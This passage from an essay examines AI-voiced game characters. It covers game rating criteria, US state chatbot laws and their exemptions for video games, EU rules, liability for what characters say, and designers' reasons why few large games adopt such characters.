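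In June 2026, PEGI made the largest changes to its rating criteria in years, but it didn't add a category for AI dialogue. PEGI (2026) now considers spending, paid random items, pressure to return to the game every day, and unrestricted communication. Reed Smith describes the last as covering communication between players, and PEGI's summary doesn't mention talking to an AI character. PEGI applied the criteria to new games from 1 June and planned to start reclassifying some existing games from 1 October. The ESRB is not adopting the changes. A spokesperson quoted in Wccftech's *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* said its age ratings depend on a game's content and the context in which players see it.

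Parents use ratings, so it matters if a rating doesn't cover what a character might say. In PEGI's survey, about 80% of parents whose children play games recognised its labels, and half of those who did said they always followed them.

### Chatbot laws and their exceptions for games

American states have moved faster than the rating boards. Irvin and colleagues counted 12 states with laws on chatbots or AI companions by July 2026. Legislators were mainly thinking of services such as Replika and Character.AI, where people form attachments to artificial friends, but their definitions can also cover game characters.

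Connecticut's law, which began to take effect in stages on 1 October 2026, covers AI that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A guard who forgets the player after each match may not meet that definition, but the characters that players can befriend in Where Winds Meet come much closer.

The law exempts a chatbot if it is a feature of a video game, its replies are limited to the game, and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects. California's exemption, in *CA SB243*, is nearly the same. Irvin and colleagues note that New York and Nebraska have no exemption for games.

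Both exemptions use the word "cannot", and testing cannot prove that a freely speaking character is unable to discuss something. A court might accept reasonable precautions instead of proof, but Irvin and colleagues warn that regulators could read the conditions narrowly. A studio could meet a strict reading by having the model choose among prewritten lines, so these laws favour the more restricted designs in the previous section.

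Irvin and colleagues also suggest that a regulator might deny the exemption to a character that runs on another company's model, on the grounds that it isn't a feature of the game. That seems far-fetched, since the exemption doesn't mention who built the technology. Their concern about subject matter is more serious. Many games deal with grief, addiction or suicide, and a character in one of them could lose the exemption by discussing these subjects as his role requires.

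Safety measures can also conflict with the exemption. Epic's characters are supposed to direct players to professional help, and it is unclear whether doing so counts as discussing self-harm. It would be perverse if a studio had to make its character ignore the player to stay exempt.

In Connecticut, the operator of a character without an exemption must, among other duties, detect signs of suicide risk and refer the player to help, and take reasonable steps to stop the character from claiming to be human. The operator must also display a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the character for a human. The state's attorney general can enforce these rules, but the law gives players no right to sue under it.

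Operators have additional duties if they know or have reason to believe that a player is under 18. They must take measures against romantic or sexual conversation, encouragement of self-harm, and techniques that keep the child talking. Those techniques include excessive praise, pretended distress when the child tries to leave, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. A list of banned words will not catch them. Forty compliments from an innkeeper in one evening might count as excessive praise even though each is harmless alone, so testers would have to judge whole conversations, and perhaps several weeks of them.

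Epic's rules for creators cover some of the same issues, but they apply only to how creators design a character. A player may still get a well-designed character to talk about a forbidden subject.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September the governor signed more bills on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions. Studios can't assume that the game exemption in the earlier Californian law also applies to these bills.

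Belitz and Hembt explain that the European Union's AI Act requires a studio to tell players when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The studio probably doesn't have to disclose that a talking blacksmith in a single-player game is AI, but it does have to disclose an AI companion that joins a group of human players and behaves like one of them. The Act also bans manipulative systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A character that infers a player's mood from their voice would probably count as high-risk, which brings much heavier duties.

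### Who answers for what a character says

When Darth Vader swore at a player, Google's model generated the words, ElevenLabs' software voiced them, and the player provoked them. Lawyers who advise studios still expect the company that released the game to bear most of the responsibility. *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026), from the American law firm Fenwick, warns that "the model said it" is generally not a defence. Belitz and Hembt likewise see a risk that European courts will attribute an AI's output to the game's provider. These are predictions, since neither guide cites a ruling about a game character's speech.

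A studio might argue that it only hosts what players create, as a forum does. Fenwick considers this harder to argue when the studio's own system generated the words. Belitz and Hembt think a middle position could suit games in which players influence the output. The studio would be liable only if it failed to act after someone reported specific content. They add that intellectual property law has no such rule for AI output yet.

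According to Fenwick, the legal question moves from what a studio wrote to whether it built reasonable safeguards. If that is right, a measured failure rate could help a studio by showing that it took care, but an internal report that predicted 25 slurs a day could hurt it by showing that it knew what to expect. Copyright claims depend less on care, because a character can infringe someone's rights without anyone intending it. A model supplier may promise to cover the cost of such a claim, but a court could still order the studio to remove the material.

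Connecticut is planning a pilot programme in which independent organisations would check AI models against good practice. A studio could use a favourable result as evidence if someone sued it over an injury or damaged property, but not in a case brought by the attorney general. Suppliers regularly retire models, so the studio would also have to check whether the result still applied to the model behind its character.

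Europe's revised Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Belitz and Hembt point out that the damage it covers includes lost or corrupted private data, so a studio could face a claim if a faulty AI system deleted a player's inventory. An AI merchant that takes a player's sword by mistake might therefore create more legal trouble for the studio than one that gives a sword away.

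### Why so few large games have such characters

Most big games still use scripts, and people who have tried to build AI characters usually give reasons for this other than the difficulty of testing.

In *Why No AI Games?*, the game designer Frank Lantz asks why five years of rapid progress in AI have produced no important new kind of game. He considers cost first. It is hard to build a game around another company's service when that company charges for every use, and bills for text and voices nearly bankrupted the party game *Death by AI*. If an exchange costs a tenth of a cent, a player who has 50 a day costs the studio about $18 a year, which is a lot for a game the player bought once. Valve suggests raising the price, charging per use, or selling subscriptions or one-off access, but any of these makes the game harder to sell.

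Many people enjoyed the chatbots in Where Winds Meet, so his next explanation, that players have rejected generative AI almost unanimously, is too strong. Still, a large publisher may well fear how players would react.

Lantz gives most weight to a third explanation, that language models are not much fun. He thinks games are enjoyable because a few simple, dependable rules combine in surprising ways, as they do with a stick or a ball. A model is complicated and vague from the start, rather like another person, so players have less to discover. He once hoped this strangeness would lead to new kinds of play. Years of prototypes changed his mind, though he hopes somebody will prove him wrong.

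Pawel Sasko, a quest designer on Cyberpunk 2077, objects to the quality of the writing and acting in AI characters. In PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk's quest director says CD Projekt Red has experimented with generative AI*, he compares the gap between AI and handwritten characters to a canyon, though he says AI could make characters more reactive. His remarks are more than a year old, and his studio is known for handwritten characters, but he had seen the studio's experiments with generative AI.

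Other companies are going ahead with AI characters. In *State of Unreal 2025 highlights for Fortnite creators*, Epic Games promised characters that would drive the game as well as talk. KRAFTON and Ubisoft are developing AI teammates. HoYoverse, the publisher of Genshin Impact, plans to spend up to $14.6 billion over three years on AI, including such characters, according to a news report cited by Irvin and colleagues. These plans show that large companies expect the technology to pay off, but Epic also sells tools to developers, and much of HoYoverse's money would go to other uses of AI.

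Neither Lantz nor Sasko names testing as the obstacle. Irvin and colleagues come closer, since the obstacles they list include characters who contradict the story's facts, along with slow responses and computing costs. Testing difficulties did not stop Epic, which let creators publish talking characters only 15 weeks after offering them for trial and little more than a year after releasing Vader.

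But these explanations overlap with the difficulty of testing. The small models that studios use to save money and time also need more testing. Lantz had prototypes that became much worse when the supplier changed the model. He counts this as a business problem, but a tester would call it a regression. Uneven abilities may also contribute to his complaint about fun. If a merchant honours a bargain one day and forgets it the next, players can't plan around him and the studio can't test him thoroughly.

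Small games give a rough way to separate these causes. An independent studio making a comedy for adults has no famous character to protect and can tolerate many odd replies. If testing were the main obstacle, such studios should have produced several hits by now. Lantz knows of only a few modest successes, which supports his explanations. However, his list is informal, and he had heard of only one of the conversational games before he went looking.

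The difficulty of testing explains how large games use these characters better than cost does. Where Winds Meet made them optional, PUBG Ally started on one map, and Epic forbids whole categories of persona. Cost could also lead a studio to make the characters optional, but it doesn't explain why Epic forbids romantic characters, which would cost no more to run than permitted ones.
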